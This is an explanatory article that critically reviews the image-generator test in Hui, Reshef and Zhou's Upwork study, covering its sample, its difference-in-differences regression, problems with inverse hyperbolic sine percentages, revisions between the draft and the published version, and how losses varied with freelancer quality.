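# Image generators and freelance design work in Hui, Reshef and Zhou's Upwork study

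## How did the study test the effect of image generators on freelancers?

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text or pictures from a written request. A freelance designer who uses an image generator may finish more jobs in a week and earn more, but a client who uses one may stop hiring the designer. Economists say that the technology complements labour in the first case and substitutes for it in the second, and theory alone does not show which effect will be larger. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied this question on Upwork, one of the largest online marketplaces for freelance work, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. Xiang Hui and Oren Reshef work at Washington University in St. Louis, and Luofeng Zhou works at New York University. Reshef said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), a news item from the university's business school, that they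 wanted to see "what the direct effect is in the very short run".

The paper has two tests. The writing test follows writers, proofreaders and copy editors after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The image test follows freelancers in design, image editing and art after April 2022, when OpenAI first showed its image generator DALL-E 2. Midjourney, a rival image generator, opened to the public that July.

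The image test serves as a check on the writing test. Writers might have lost work after November 2022 for some reason unconnected with ChatGPT, such as a seasonal lull. In a column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, Hui, Reshef and Zhou argued that it would be a strange coincidence if an unrelated cause also hit a different group of workers just after a different tool came out. Their 2023 working paper of the same title put the image test in an appendix as one of several robustness checks, while the published version puts it beside the writing test in the main table. The two tests are not fully independent, because they share a platform, a method and a single download of data, and a flaw in any of these would affect both.

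### Upwork and the freelancers in the sample

On Upwork, a client posts a job with a description, a category, the skills required and a timeline. Freelancers send proposals or answer an invitation, and the client hires one or more of them. Most jobs are remote and small to medium-sized.

In a later Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the authors explained why a market like Upwork should react early. Ordinary employment contracts are rigid, and most jobs bundle many tasks, such as answering emails, sitting in meetings and dealing with clients. Software that can do one of them rarely removes the job. An Upwork contract may cover a single illustration, so a client who wants to try an image generator can simply not post the next job, without laying anyone off. The authors acknowledged that, for this reason, the results may not carry over to salaried designers. They also could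 not see work outside Upwork, so a designer who lost jobs there may have found others elsewhere. However, they cited earlier research suggesting that few freelancers work on several platforms at once.

In April 2023, Hui, Reshef and Zhou used Upwork's data interface to collect every searchable profile and its full job history. The data covered 568,647 freelancers in 215 occupations, the finest level of Upwork's classification. They kept people who worked in a single field and had completed at least one job. Because some freelancers pad their histories with sham jobs, they also dropped anyone whose first job paid less than 5% or more than 500% of the average of their first five. This left an image sample of 80,983 people according to the paper's table of descriptive statistics, or 80,993 according to a footnote.

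The authors then turned each history into monthly records, so the unit of observation is the freelancer-month. A job counts in the month it starts. The average freelancer in the image sample started 0.42 jobs a month and earned about $230. Freelancers had work in only 24% of months, so the typical record is a zero. Earnings were also very uneven, with a monthly standard deviation close to $2,000.

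Because the data come from a single download, they also omit closed accounts. If designers who lost their clients in late 2022 deleted their profiles, the sample leaves out the people the tools hurt most, and the measured decline is too small. Occupations are recorded only as of April 2023, so an illustrator who had switched to video editing by then appears as a video editor for the whole period.

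### Who counts as affected

The treated group, the freelancers whom the authors assumed the tools would affect, offers design, image editing and art services. It excludes video and audio editors. The control group consists of freelancers in all other occupations except writing, which the authors left out because it is the treated group in the other test. In the Brookings article, they gave administrative services, video editing and data entry as examples of work that the early tools should hardly affect. A side analysis in the paper covers only treated freelancers and includes 12,889 of them, which suggests that the treated group makes up about a sixth of the image sample.

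Hui and colleagues considered this a cleaner comparison than the one for ChatGPT. ChatGPT can help with work in almost any occupation, so the control group in the writing test was partly exposed to it too. They argued that occupations that do not revolve around images are unlikely to be affected by image generators "directly or even indirectly".

The claim that image generators did not directly affect the control groups is easy to accept, since no image generator of 2022 could enter data or keep books. The claim that they had no indirect effect is less certain, and in the 2023 draft Hui and colleagues had claimed only that the control groups were "not directly affected". Web development and digital marketing jobs often need some graphics. A web developer who generates the illustrations may win work that would once have gone partly to a designer, and the comparison would then count the developer's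 gain as an extra loss for designers. Designers short of work may also bid for related jobs and lower earnings in the control group, which would hide part of their own loss. Hui and colleagues noted that they could not test directly for either kind of spillover.

### From two differences to a regression

The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. In an invented example, designers averaged 0.50 jobs a month before image generators were released and 0.44 after, while other freelancers went from 0.40 to 0.38. Designers lost 0.06 jobs a month and the others lost 0.02, so the estimated effect of the image generators is the remaining loss of 0.04. This estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that designers would also have lost 0.02 without image generators.

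With some 81,000 people and many months, the authors ran the same subtraction as a regression:

Yᵢₜ = β (Postₜ × Tᵢ) + Xᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *i* stands for a freelancer, *t* for a month, and Y for the outcome, such as the number of jobs. Post equals 1 in months after April 2022 and 0 before. T equals 1 for designers, the treated group. The product of Post and T is 1 only for designers after April 2022, and its coefficient β is the study's estimate of the effect, corresponding to the 0.04 in the example.

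The freelancer fixed effect αᵢ absorbs whatever is constant about a person, such as talent or country, so the regression compares each freelancer with the same freelancer at other times. The month fixed effect δₜ absorbs whatever affects all freelancers in a given month, such as a slow December. X stands for characteristics that change over time: average feedback score, past monthly income and number of previous jobs. Image generators can affect these controls too. A designer who loses work in August has a lower past income in September, and adjusting for that income may remove part of the effect.

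Hui, Reshef and Zhou measured Y as total jobs and as total income, then split the effect into an extensive and an intensive margin. The extensive margin is whether a freelancer starts any job in a month. The intensive margin is how many jobs, or how much income, a freelancer gets in months with at least one job.

The regression uses the inverse hyperbolic sine (IHS) of jobs and income, ln(y + √(y² + 1)). Economists often take logarithms so that they can read coefficients as percentages, but zero has no logarithm, and three quarters of these freelancer-months are zeros. The IHS of zero is zero, and at large values the IHS changes by almost the same amount as the logarithm. When income falls from $230 to $220, a drop of 4.3%, the IHS falls by 0.044. For small counts, changes in the IHS no longer approximate percentage changes. Going from two jobs to one halves the workload and lowers the IHS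 by 0.56, while going from one job to none lowers it by 0.88. When income drops to zero, the change in the IHS also depends on the unit. A drop from $230 to nothing lowers it by 6.1 if the data are in dollars and by 10.7 if they are in cents. Hui, Reshef and Zhou read their coefficients as percentages throughout, but it is safer to treat those percentages as approximate.

The last term, ε, is the error. Freelancers in one occupation are affected by the same changes in that occupation, so 5,000 logo designers do not provide 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hui, Reshef and Zhou therefore clustered the standard errors, their measure of statistical uncertainty, by occupation. The image test has 192 such clusters, which gives a much more cautious estimate of uncertainty than treating the roughly 1.5 million freelancer-months in the regression as independent.

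Hui, Reshef and Zhou also ran an event study to check the parallel-trends assumption. It replaces the single β with a separate coefficient for each month, measured against April 2022. The earlier coefficients should be near zero if designers and the control group were moving together beforehand, and the later ones should be negative if the tools did harm. The check is useful, but the graph for the image test starts around October 2021, about six months before the release. Those months run from autumn to spring, so they cannot show whether design work normally declines in summer.

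### When the tools became available

The meaning of "after April 2022" matters because few people could use DALL-E 2 that spring. OpenAI began in April with a preview for 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 18 May it started adding up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, according to Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). At that rate it would have admitted about 9,000 more people by 20 July, when it began inviting a million people and gave users full rights to sell their images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). OpenAI removed the waiting list in late September, when DALL-E had more than 1.5 million users. By early November it had over 3 million, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

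Midjourney was already running in a closed test in February 2022. In *Legacy Features*, the company describes its versions from before July as painterly and of "low coherency". The open beta began in July with a better third version. VentureBeat dated it to the middle of the month, while The Decoder's *Midjourney* puts it a week after OpenAI's announcement. For ten dollars a month, customers got 200 prompts with four designs each, and most could use the results commercially.

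A third generator, Stable Diffusion, followed on 22 August. Anyone could download it and build on it for free, and its licence allowed commercial use. According to Stability AI's *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion*, it gained more than 10 million users in two months. Hui and colleagues named only DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, but their regression cannot separate the effects of different tools, so β includes any effect Stable Diffusion had on designers' work.

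So broad public access began in late July or August, three months or so after the authors' cut-off. They called the April date conservative, and in the simplest case it is. Suppose the "after" period has twelve months, the tools do nothing in the first three and lower designers' work by 4% in the other nine. The regression averages over all twelve and returns 3%. (A date that is too late dilutes the effect as well, because affected months then end up in the baseline.)

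The argument holds only if nothing else affected designers' work in those months, when few people had access to image generators. If their work was already declining in May and June, perhaps because clients were cutting advertising budgets, an early cut-off counts that decline as an effect of image generators, and the estimate is too large. The timing in the event study helps somewhat in checking for this. A drop that begins in August would fit the tools' history much better than one that begins in May, which would be hard to attribute to DALL-E 2 because OpenAI was then admitting a thousand people a week.

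### Which months does the image test cover?

The end of the period is harder to establish than the beginning. Hui, Reshef and Zhou wrote that they restricted their data to January 2022 through April 2023, which is 16 months. The writing sample is consistent with this, with an average of 15.6 observations per freelancer. But the image sample has 1,498,086 observations for 80,983 freelancers, an average of 18.5 each, which is more than 16 months allow. The graph for the image test has an axis marked from October 2021 to October 2022.

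A period from October 2021 to April 2023 would reconcile most of this. Over those 19 months, the image sample would contain 97% of all possible freelancer-months, the same share as the writing sample has over its 16 months. In the 2023 draft, Hui and colleagues also mentioned a "longer post-period time window" for the image test, as one would expect if both tests ended in the same month. But they wrote in the Brookings article that their data cover only the first six to eight months after the releases, which would put the end of the image test in late 2022. The arithmetic makes the longer period more likely, but the authors never state it.

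If this timeline is right, five of the twelve "after" months fall after ChatGPT's release, which makes the comparison less reliable. From December 2022 on, ChatGPT could have affected freelancers in the control group. If it took work from them, it narrowed the gap between them and designers, so the study understates the harm from image generators. If it brought them work, the study overstates that harm. ChatGPT may also have changed the demand for designers. Image generators were improving over the same months too. Midjourney made its rebuilt fourth version the default in December 2022 and its fifth in March 2023, so the estimate may partly reflect much better products than those available to the public in the summer of 2022.

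## How far did image freelancers' jobs and earnings fall, and how firm are the numbers?

Hui and colleagues estimate that after April 2022, monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and monthly income by 5.2% for designers, image editors and artists on Upwork, relative to freelancers in other occupations. The standard errors are 0.5 and 1.9 percentage points, which give 95% confidence intervals of about 1% to 3% for jobs and 1.5% to 9% for income. Both intervals exclude zero, but the income interval is wide enough that the loss could be slight or serious.

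The chance that a designer started any job in a given month (the extensive margin) fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3. That is a relative drop of about 6% from a baseline of 24%. Among the 12,889 designers in the study's side analysis, about 180 fewer started a job in a typical month.

The evidence on the intensive margin is weaker. In months with at least one job, designers took on 1.8% fewer jobs, a result significant only at the 10% level, and earned 2.8% less, which is not statistically significant. These estimates are also harder to interpret because the designers who found work after April 2022 may differ from those who found it before. If the tools mainly eliminated months in which designers would have had one small job, the remaining months would average more jobs and higher earnings, and the estimates would understate the harm.

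The event study breaks the average effect down by month. Hui and colleagues published the monthly estimates as a graph, not a table, and described "sharp, persistent, and growing decreases" in jobs and income after the release. The scale of the jobs graph ends at −0.04, so no month shows a gap of more than about 4%. In their Brookings article, they took the widening gap as a sign of more than a short-term shock. The widening fits the spread of image generators during 2022, but a slow decline in design work from some other cause would look much the same. Knowing the month when the drop began would help to separate the two explanations, but they do not name it in the text.

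### Do the estimates hold up under other methods?

Hui and colleagues re-estimated the image test in several ways. The table gives their coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. They read a coefficient of −0.021 for jobs as a 2.1% fall, while −0.014 in the "any job" column means a fall of 1.4 percentage points.

| Version of the image test | Jobs | Income | Any job in the month | Jobs, in months with work | Income, in months with work |
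|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.021 (0.005) | −0.052 (0.019) | −0.014 (0.003) | −0.018 (0.009) | −0.028 (0.019) |
| No control variables | −0.032 (0.006) | −0.022 (0.024) | −0.008 (0.003) | −0.055 (0.012) | −0.020 (0.018) |
| Standard errors by industry | −0.021 (0.004) | −0.052 (0.022) | −0.014 (0.002) | −0.018 (0.005) | −0.028 (0.017) |
| Matched freelancers | −0.019 (0.004) | −0.048 (0.015) | −0.010 (0.002) | −0.035 (0.020) | −0.070 (0.034) |
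| Same designers a year earlier | −0.043 (0.005) | −0.170 (0.020) | −0.035 (0.003) | −0.014 (0.009) | −0.093 (0.022) |

The income result is sensitive to the control variables. Without them, the fall in income shrinks from 5.2% to 2.2% and is no longer significant, while the fall in jobs grows from 2.1% to 3.2%. Hui and colleagues wrote that the estimates without controls "remain largely the same magnitude", but this overstates the similarity in the image test, where the controls more than double the income estimate. The income result is significant only after adjusting for things that image generators may themselves have changed.

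Other ways of measuring uncertainty make little difference. When Hui, Reshef and Zhou grouped freelancers into 60 industries instead of 192 occupations, to allow for shocks that hit related occupations together, the fall in income stayed significant at the 5% level. They also used the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for data with few clusters, which gave t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of −4.6 for jobs and −2.7 for income. A t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant.

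Hui, Reshef and Zhou also ran a matched analysis, which grouped freelancers by past employment, past income, education, badges, success rate and hourly rate, and compared designers with similar people in other occupations. It found a 1.9% fall in jobs and a 4.8% fall in income, close to the main results. This makes it less likely that the main results come from differences in experience or price between designers and the control group. But the data on badges, success rates and hourly rates came from April 2023, when the image tools could already have changed them. The matched sample also contains 195 occupations, while the main image sample has 192, although matching can only remove occupations. The writing test has 195 occupations, and its matched sample is almost the same size as the one for images (1,304,312 observations against 1,300,269). The paper does not explain this, so the matched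 result deserves less weight than its small standard errors suggest.

The event study covers too few months to check for seasonality. Hui, Reshef and Zhou addressed this by comparing designers with themselves in the same calendar months a year earlier, which removes any regular summer dip. They found much larger falls of 4.3% in jobs and 17.0% in income. However, this comparison doesn't use other occupations to remove platform-wide trends. If clients everywhere spent less on freelancers in 2022 than in 2021, that decline counts as an effect of image generators. So does ordinary attrition, as when a designer who was busy in 2021 moves into other work. The check makes a purely seasonal explanation less likely, but the 17.0% is a poor estimate of the tools' effect.

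Hui and colleagues also tried models that need no IHS transformation. A logit model estimates that designers' odds of having any job fell by about 10%. From a starting chance of 24%, that is a fall of about two percentage points, somewhat more than the main estimate. A Poisson model, a standard choice for counts with many zeros, gives −0.053 for the number of jobs, but with a standard error of 0.314, which is oddly large for 1.5 million observations. The confidence interval runs from a halving of designers' jobs to a rise of about 75%, so the result is not evidence for or against an effect. The related negative binomial model gives −0.028 with a standard error of 0.010, but that standard error does not account for shocks shared within occupations.

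The most robust finding is that fewer designers found work in a given month. Every version that measures this shows a statistically significant drop, which is between 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points in all but the year-earlier comparison and the logit. The fall in the total number of jobs is nearly as robust, with the Poisson model as the one exception. The evidence that income fell is weaker, and the size of that fall is also uncertain.

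### Why "5.2%" is not an ordinary percentage

The income coefficient, like the IHS itself, depends on the unit used to measure money. The econometricians Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that this happens with any transformation that is defined at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values, whenever a treatment changes the share of zeros. A researcher can make the estimate as large or as small as they like by changing the unit. A true percentage is the same in dollars, cents or yuan, so Chen and Roth argued that researchers should not read such coefficients as percentages.

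A rise in income from zero to $200 has no percentage change, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero, so how much it counts depends on the unit. Switching from dollars to cents would not change how much a drop from $200 to $190 counts, but a drop from $200 to zero would count for ln(100), or about 4.6, more.

Chen and Roth showed that multiplying the outcome by a factor *a* moves the estimate by approximately

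ln(*a*) × (effect on the chance of a non-zero outcome).

In the image test, the effect on the chance of having any job is −0.014. Measuring income in cents instead of dollars would therefore change the income coefficient by about 4.6 × −0.014 = −0.064, from −0.052 to about −0.12. The reported fall would grow from 5.2% to about 12%, even though designers' actual earnings would be the same. In yuan, at seven to the dollar, the fall would be about 8%.

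This calculation from the paper's table is approximate, and it assumes that the chance of earning anything fell by about as much as the chance of starting a job. Another result in the paper supports it. Hui and colleagues repeated the income regression with ln(1 + *y*) in place of the IHS. For large values the IHS is close to ln(2*y*), so switching from ln(1 + *y*) to the IHS is like doubling every income. By the formula, this should change the estimate by 0.69 × −0.014, or about −0.010. The estimates are −0.042 with ln(1 + *y*) and −0.052 with the IHS, a difference of −0.010.

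The problem is common in economics. Chen and Roth re-ran ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used the IHS, multiplying each outcome by 100. In five of the ten, the estimate changed by more than 100%, as it would in the image test. Changing the unit can also affect statistical significance, because the t-statistic of the income estimate approaches that of the extensive margin as the unit gets smaller. For designers, the t-statistic is about −2.7 for income and −4.8 for the extensive margin, so measuring income in cents would probably make the result look both larger and more certain.

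Hui and colleagues treated the coefficient as an ordinary percentage when they estimated what generative AI might cost Upwork. They applied 5.2% to the company's 2023 revenue of more than $689 million and concluded that it could lose about $34 million a year if the tools came to substitute for all jobs on the platform. If they had measured income in cents, the same method would have given about $80 million.

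The published 2.1% fall in jobs is a fall of 0.021 in the inverse hyperbolic sine (IHS) of monthly jobs, not an ordinary percentage. A freelancer's first job in a month raises the IHS by 0.88, and each further job adds less. An average fall of 0.021 therefore requires at least 0.024 lost jobs per designer per month, unless busy designers gained jobs while others lost them. That is about 6% of the sample average of 0.42 jobs a month, nearly three times the published figure. The estimate is rough because the paper does not give the average for designers alone, but it fits the 6% relative drop in the chance of having any work. The Poisson coefficient also corresponds to a fall of about 5%, though it is imprecise.

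No similar shortcut exists for income. Chen and Roth suggest dividing the average change in dollars by what average income would have been without the treatment. Researchers can often estimate this ratio with a Poisson regression. Hui and colleagues reported a Poisson model for jobs but not for income, so their paper doesn't give a true percentage for designers' lost earnings.

### The larger estimates in the 2023 draft

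Hui and colleagues reported much larger falls for designers in their July 2023 working paper than in the published version. In the working paper, monthly jobs fell by 3.7% (standard error 1.0 points) and monthly income by 9.4% (2.3 points). The chance of getting any job in a month fell by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the published version. WashU Olin publicised the 3.7% and 9.4% figures that August as "even steeper declines" than those for writers, and readers may still come across them.

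The writing test has the same main estimates and number of observations in both versions. The image test shrank by 36%, from 2,349,076 observations to 1,498,086. Neither the published paper nor the Brookings article explains the change.

The revision probably removed several months from the "before" period of the image test, and it may have removed some from the end as well. Based on the number of observations and the 92,457 freelancers listed in the draft, the draft's image test had at least 25 monthly records per person on average, compared with 18.5 in the published version. Because Hui, Reshef and Zhou downloaded their data in April 2023, a period of 25 months or more must have begun by spring 2021. The published test seems to begin in October 2021.

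How to interpret the smaller estimate depends on which months the authors dropped. If they dropped only early months, designers were doing better relative to other freelancers in early and mid-2021 than in the winter before DALL-E 2. Their relative decline would then have begun before image generators arrived, which would cast doubt on the parallel trends assumption. If the authors also dropped months from early 2023, part of the difference between the estimates may reflect an effect that grew over time. A change in which freelancers they included could also have contributed.

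The revision moved the income estimate by 4.2 percentage points, more than twice the estimate's published standard error. The standard error measures uncertainty from chance differences between occupations, but not from the choice of period and sample. The uncertainty about designers' losses is therefore larger than the published confidence intervals suggest.

### Missing freelancers, outside work and competition

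Both versions omit closed accounts and private profiles, and the authors could not estimate how many profiles were private. The missing closed accounts probably make the measured decline too small, but designers who leave the platform without closing their profiles can have the opposite effect. A designer who took a salaried job in September 2022 and left the old profile online appears in the data as a freelancer with no work, just like one whose clients switched to Midjourney. If designers left for such jobs more often than other freelancers did, the study overstates the harm.

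Hui, Reshef and Zhou rely on a 2017 study by the economist John Horton to address whether designers replaced lost Upwork jobs with work elsewhere. They cite it as evidence that online and offline hiring are not close substitutes, which makes such replacement less likely. Horton's study predates the pandemic, though, and remote work has since become far more common, so his finding may not hold as well for 2022.

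The economists Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, raised a more basic objection to the 2023 draft's use of freelancers' job counts. They argued that freelancers win jobs infrequently and for many reasons, so a fall in employment may come from supply factors or survivorship bias. On the platform they studied, clients awarded only about a quarter of the jobs they posted. The economists therefore counted job posts, which show what work clients wanted whether or not they hired anyone.

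The average number of jobs per designer can fall even when clients want as many logos as before. Suppose clients award 250 logo jobs a month among 500 designers, an average of 0.50 each. If 20 more designers join and the number of jobs stays the same, the average falls to 0.48, a drop of 4%. Hui and colleagues would see only the falling average. The control group removes this effect if other occupations attract newcomers at the same rate, but not if design attracts them at a higher rate.

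In the published paper, Hui and colleagues acknowledged that they "cannot distinguish between demand and supply effects". They collected job posts only for jobs that a freelancer in their data had won, and about half of those posts were private. A client who used DALL-E 2 instead of hiring would not appear in such data. Hui and colleagues nevertheless suggest in the abstract that generative AI may "reduce overall demand for workers", which is a stronger conclusion than the image test can support. Image generators may also have hurt established designers by helping newcomers offer design work, in which case clients could have hired as many people as before.

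## Does the pattern match what happened to writers after ChatGPT?

The writing test covers 79,322 freelancers and compares writers and editors with the others before and after ChatGPT's release. Hui and colleagues chose writing because earlier research ranked it among the five occupations most exposed to ChatGPT, and because people searched Google for "GPT writing" far more often than for "GPT" with any other Upwork field. Freelancers in this sample were a little less busy than those in the image test. On average, they started 0.35 jobs and earned about $180 a month.

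The declines are almost the same in the two tests. Monthly jobs fell by 2.0% for writers and 2.1% for image freelancers, and monthly income fell by 5.2% for both. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Writing test | Image test |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −0.020 (0.004) | −0.021 (0.005) |
| Income | −0.052 (0.016) | −0.052 (0.019) |
| Any job in the month | −0.012 (0.002) | −0.014 (0.003) |
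| Jobs, in months with work | −0.047 (0.011) | −0.018 (0.009) |
| Income, in months with work | −0.051 (0.033) | −0.028 (0.019) |
| Jobs, against a year earlier | −0.015 (0.004) | −0.043 (0.005) |
| Income, against a year earlier | −0.095 (0.018) | −0.170 (0.020) |

Hui and colleagues called the estimates "almost identical". They concluded that their design is valid, since the same coincidence is unlikely to happen twice, and that the result extends beyond ChatGPT and writing. In their later Brookings article, they called the size of the two effects "identical".

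Both conclusions require only that the two effects go in the same direction. There is no economic reason to expect a chatbot and an image generator to reduce income by the same share in two different occupations, so equal losses would not make the research design more credible than similar losses would.

### How close is the match?

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in income runs from about 2% to 8% for writers and from 1.5% to 9% for image freelancers. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The fall for image freelancers could therefore be nearly five points larger or smaller than the fall for writers. Even if the tools had the same effect on both groups, the two estimates would typically differ by a point or two, so their agreement to a tenth of a point is partly luck.

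The 2023 draft reported the same 5.2% for writers but 9.4% for image freelancers. The two figures became equal only when Hui and colleagues changed the sample for the image test.

The tests also average over different lengths of time. The writing test covers at most five months after ChatGPT's release, so the "six to eight months" in the Brookings article cannot apply to it. The image test probably covers twelve months. Anyone could use ChatGPT from the first day, but image generators were not widely available for the first three months of their test. If they had no effect in those months, an average loss of 5.2% over twelve months means a loss of about 6.9% over the other nine. The writing estimate may also be too small. Hui and colleagues regard it as a lower bound to the extent that ChatGPT also took work from the control group.

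Among freelancers who still had work, whether writers or image freelancers saw the larger fall in jobs depends on the control variables. With the controls, writers took 4.7% fewer jobs and image freelancers took 1.8% fewer, a gap about twice its standard error. Without them, writers still took 4.7% fewer, but image freelancers took 5.5% fewer.

The two groups differ more in the comparison with the previous year. Income fell by 9.5% for writers and 17.0% for image freelancers. The chance of having any job in a month fell by a statistically insignificant 0.3 percentage points for writers and by 3.5 points for image freelancers. However, platform-wide trends may explain some of the gap, because this comparison does not remove them and the two tests compare different months.

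Models that don't use the inverse hyperbolic sine (IHS) reverse the order of the groups, with larger declines for writers than for image freelancers. The Poisson and negative binomial models both imply that writers' jobs fell by about 14%, with a Poisson confidence interval of roughly 4% to 24%. For image freelancers, the same models give declines of about 5% and 3%, though the Poisson estimate is too imprecise to be informative. In the logit model, the odds of having any job fell by about 18% for writers and 10% for image freelancers.

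Writers lost more by some methods, image freelancers lost more by others, and the main specification shows similar losses for both. But every version of both tests shows a fall in jobs, and every version that measures income shows a fall in income, although not all of these are statistically significant. The income results in both tests also depend on control variables. Without them, the fall in writers' income shrinks to 3.5% and is no longer statistically significant, and much the same happens for image freelancers.

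The effects on designers and writers go in the same direction, which is good evidence against explanations tied to one date or one occupation, such as a winter slump in copywriting work. We can infer little from the effects being equal in size.

### Did better freelancers lose more?

Economists have usually found that skilled workers and high-quality suppliers suffer less when market conditions worsen. Hui and colleagues tested whether this held on Upwork by estimating how the effect of the tools varied with six measures of a freelancer's quality. Just before each release, they measured the number of past jobs, total past earnings, and the average skill level clients had asked for in those jobs (1 for entry, 2 for intermediate and 3 for expert). They observed the other three measures only in April 2023. These were Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, the success rate on the profile and the hourly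 rate.

A negative coefficient in the table means the loss was larger for freelancers who scored higher on the measure. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Image: jobs | Image: income | Writers: jobs | Writers: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past jobs | 0.004 (0.002) | 0.007 (0.011) | −0.002 (0.003) | −0.015 (0.013) |
| Past earnings | −0.011* (0.002) | −0.033* (0.008) | −0.005* (0.002) | −0.017 (0.009) |
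| Skill level of past jobs | −0.031* (0.009) | −0.088* (0.040) | −0.012* (0.006) | −0.027 (0.017) |
| Top Rated badge | −0.005 (0.005) | −0.039 (0.033) | −0.024* (0.007) | −0.087* (0.033) |
| Hourly rate | −0.005 (0.005) | −0.014 (0.019) | −0.010* (0.003) | −0.043* (0.018) |
| Success rate | −0.025* (0.005) | −0.097* (0.037) | −0.028* (0.007) | −0.107* (0.030) |

Among image freelancers, losses grew with past earnings, the skill level of past jobs and the success rate. They were not significantly larger for freelancers with more past jobs, a Top Rated badge or a higher hourly rate. Among writers, the badge and a higher hourly rate were also associated with larger losses. Top Rated writers lost about 4% of their jobs and 14% of their income, compared with 1.7% and 5.4% for writers without the badge.

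Better freelancers were not significantly safer on any of the six measures, in either group. This supports the authors' more cautious conclusion, that quality gave no protection. They described the stronger claim, that top freelancers lost more, as "suggestive", and told WashU Olin in 2023 that the results on skill were not definitive. The Brookings article is less cautious and presents the larger losses of skilled freelancers as a finding.

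The success rate is a doubtful measure of quality. It averages 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.46, and a rate between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if most values are close to 0 or 1. Many freelancers probably had no score and appear in the data as zeros. The coefficient may therefore reflect the difference between freelancers with an established record and those without one, rather than between good and mediocre designers.

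The results for image freelancers also changed between versions. In the 2023 draft, Hui and colleagues split freelancers at the median of each measure. Image freelancers with an above-median number of past jobs lost 4.2% of their jobs, while those below the median lost nothing. In the published version, the number of past jobs makes no significant difference. The pattern for past earnings remains in the published version. In the draft, image freelancers with above-median earnings lost a further 7% of jobs and nearly 15% of income, compared with 1.2% and 2.9% for writers. Hui and colleagues suggested that the image test showed larger effects because it covered a longer period, in which more clients could adopt the tools and the tools could improve.

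### What does an extra 1% of past earnings cost?

Hui and colleagues misstate their results for past earnings in the published paper. They write that image freelancers lost a further 1.1% of jobs and 3.3% of income for each 1% increase in their prior earnings. This cannot be right, because doubling a number takes about 70 steps of 1%, so a designer who had earned twice as much as another would lose an extra 77% of jobs and more than 200% of income.

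The error comes from the units. Past earnings were transformed with the inverse hyperbolic sine (IHS), so the coefficient of −0.011 gives the change in the effect when the IHS of past earnings rises by one. For all but tiny amounts, that takes a rise by a factor of about 2.7, for example from $1,000 to $2,700. A 1% rise increases the IHS by only 0.01, so the extra loss is a hundredth of the figure in the paper, or about 0.011% of jobs and 0.033% of income.

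The paper's coefficients show how large the differences between freelancers really are. For image freelancers, the estimated effect on jobs is

0.054 − 0.011 × IHS(past earnings).

The inverse hyperbolic sine (IHS) of $100 is about 5.3, which gives 0.054 − 0.058 = −0.004, a loss of about 0.4%. The IHS is 7.6 at $1,000 and 9.9 at $10,000, which gives losses of 3.0% and 5.5%. Each tenfold increase in past earnings adds about 2.5 percentage points to the loss. The same calculation for income and for writers gives the other columns of this table.

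| Past earnings on Upwork | Image: jobs | Image: income | Writers: jobs | Writers: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −0.4% | −0.4% | −1.8% | −6.2% |
| $1,000 | −3.0% | −8.0% | −3.0% | −10.1% |
| $10,000 | −5.5% | −15.6% | −4.2% | −14.0% |

These figures are rough because they rest on rounded coefficients, treat changes in the IHS as percentages, and assume that the effect is linear in the IHS of past earnings. Below about $70 of past earnings, the same formula predicts that image freelancers gained jobs. Still, the estimated effect differs markedly between someone who has done a few small jobs and an established designer, and it changes more steeply with past earnings for image freelancers than for writers.

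INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a news release from the association that publishes *Organization Science*, repeats the paper's misreading. It quotes Hui as saying that for every 1% increase in past earnings, freelancers lose an additional 0.5% of job opportunities and 1.7% of monthly income. Those are the coefficients for writers, but the correct figures are 0.005% and 0.017%.

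### Why might established freelancers lose more?

Hui and colleagues offered three possible explanations and acknowledged that their data could not separate them, since they did not observe who used AI.

Better freelancers may do different work. If experienced designers mostly sell finished illustrations while beginners mostly clean up photographs, for example, a program that generates whole pictures threatens the experienced designers first. Losses rose with the level of expertise that clients requested, which fits this explanation. But the study had this measure for only about half of its observations, and it did not compare the content of the jobs.

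Another possibility is that AI helps weaker freelancers more, narrowing the gap between them and the best. Reshef told WashU Olin that for higher-quality workers, "instead of being protected, you're losing your competitive edge." Experiments with AI tools partly support this, but mainly for text and simple tasks. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that novices tend to benefit more in simple tasks, while results for complex tasks are mixed. In one customer-support centre, an AI assistant raised the productivity of the least experienced agents by up to 30% and did little for the most skilled. But in a telemarketing firm, a chatbot that screened customers mainly helped the best salespeople. Only five of the 18 controlled experiments in the review used complex tasks. Design jobs range from resizing a logo to creating a whole brand, so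 these results do not show which designers gained most.

The last explanation is price. Hui and colleagues found that better freelancers charged more per job and did not cut their prices significantly after the tools came out, so a cheap substitute would hurt them most. This explanation fits the writers, whose losses grew with their hourly rate, better than it fits the image freelancers, whose hourly rate made no significant difference to their losses.

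A simpler explanation is that freelancers with little work have less work to lose. Suppose image generators reduce everyone's chance of finding a job by the same 5%, and that nobody has more than one job a month. A designer who used to work in 10% of months now works in 9.5%, and their average IHS of jobs falls by 0.004. One who used to work in 80% of months now works in 76%, and their average falls by 0.035. These would appear in the regression as losses of 0.4% and 3.5%, although both designers lost the same share of their work. The actual estimates for past earnings, which run from 0.4% to 5.5%, follow much the same pattern. The main evidence against this explanation is that losses did not grow with the number of past jobs, which should also separate busy designers from idle ones.

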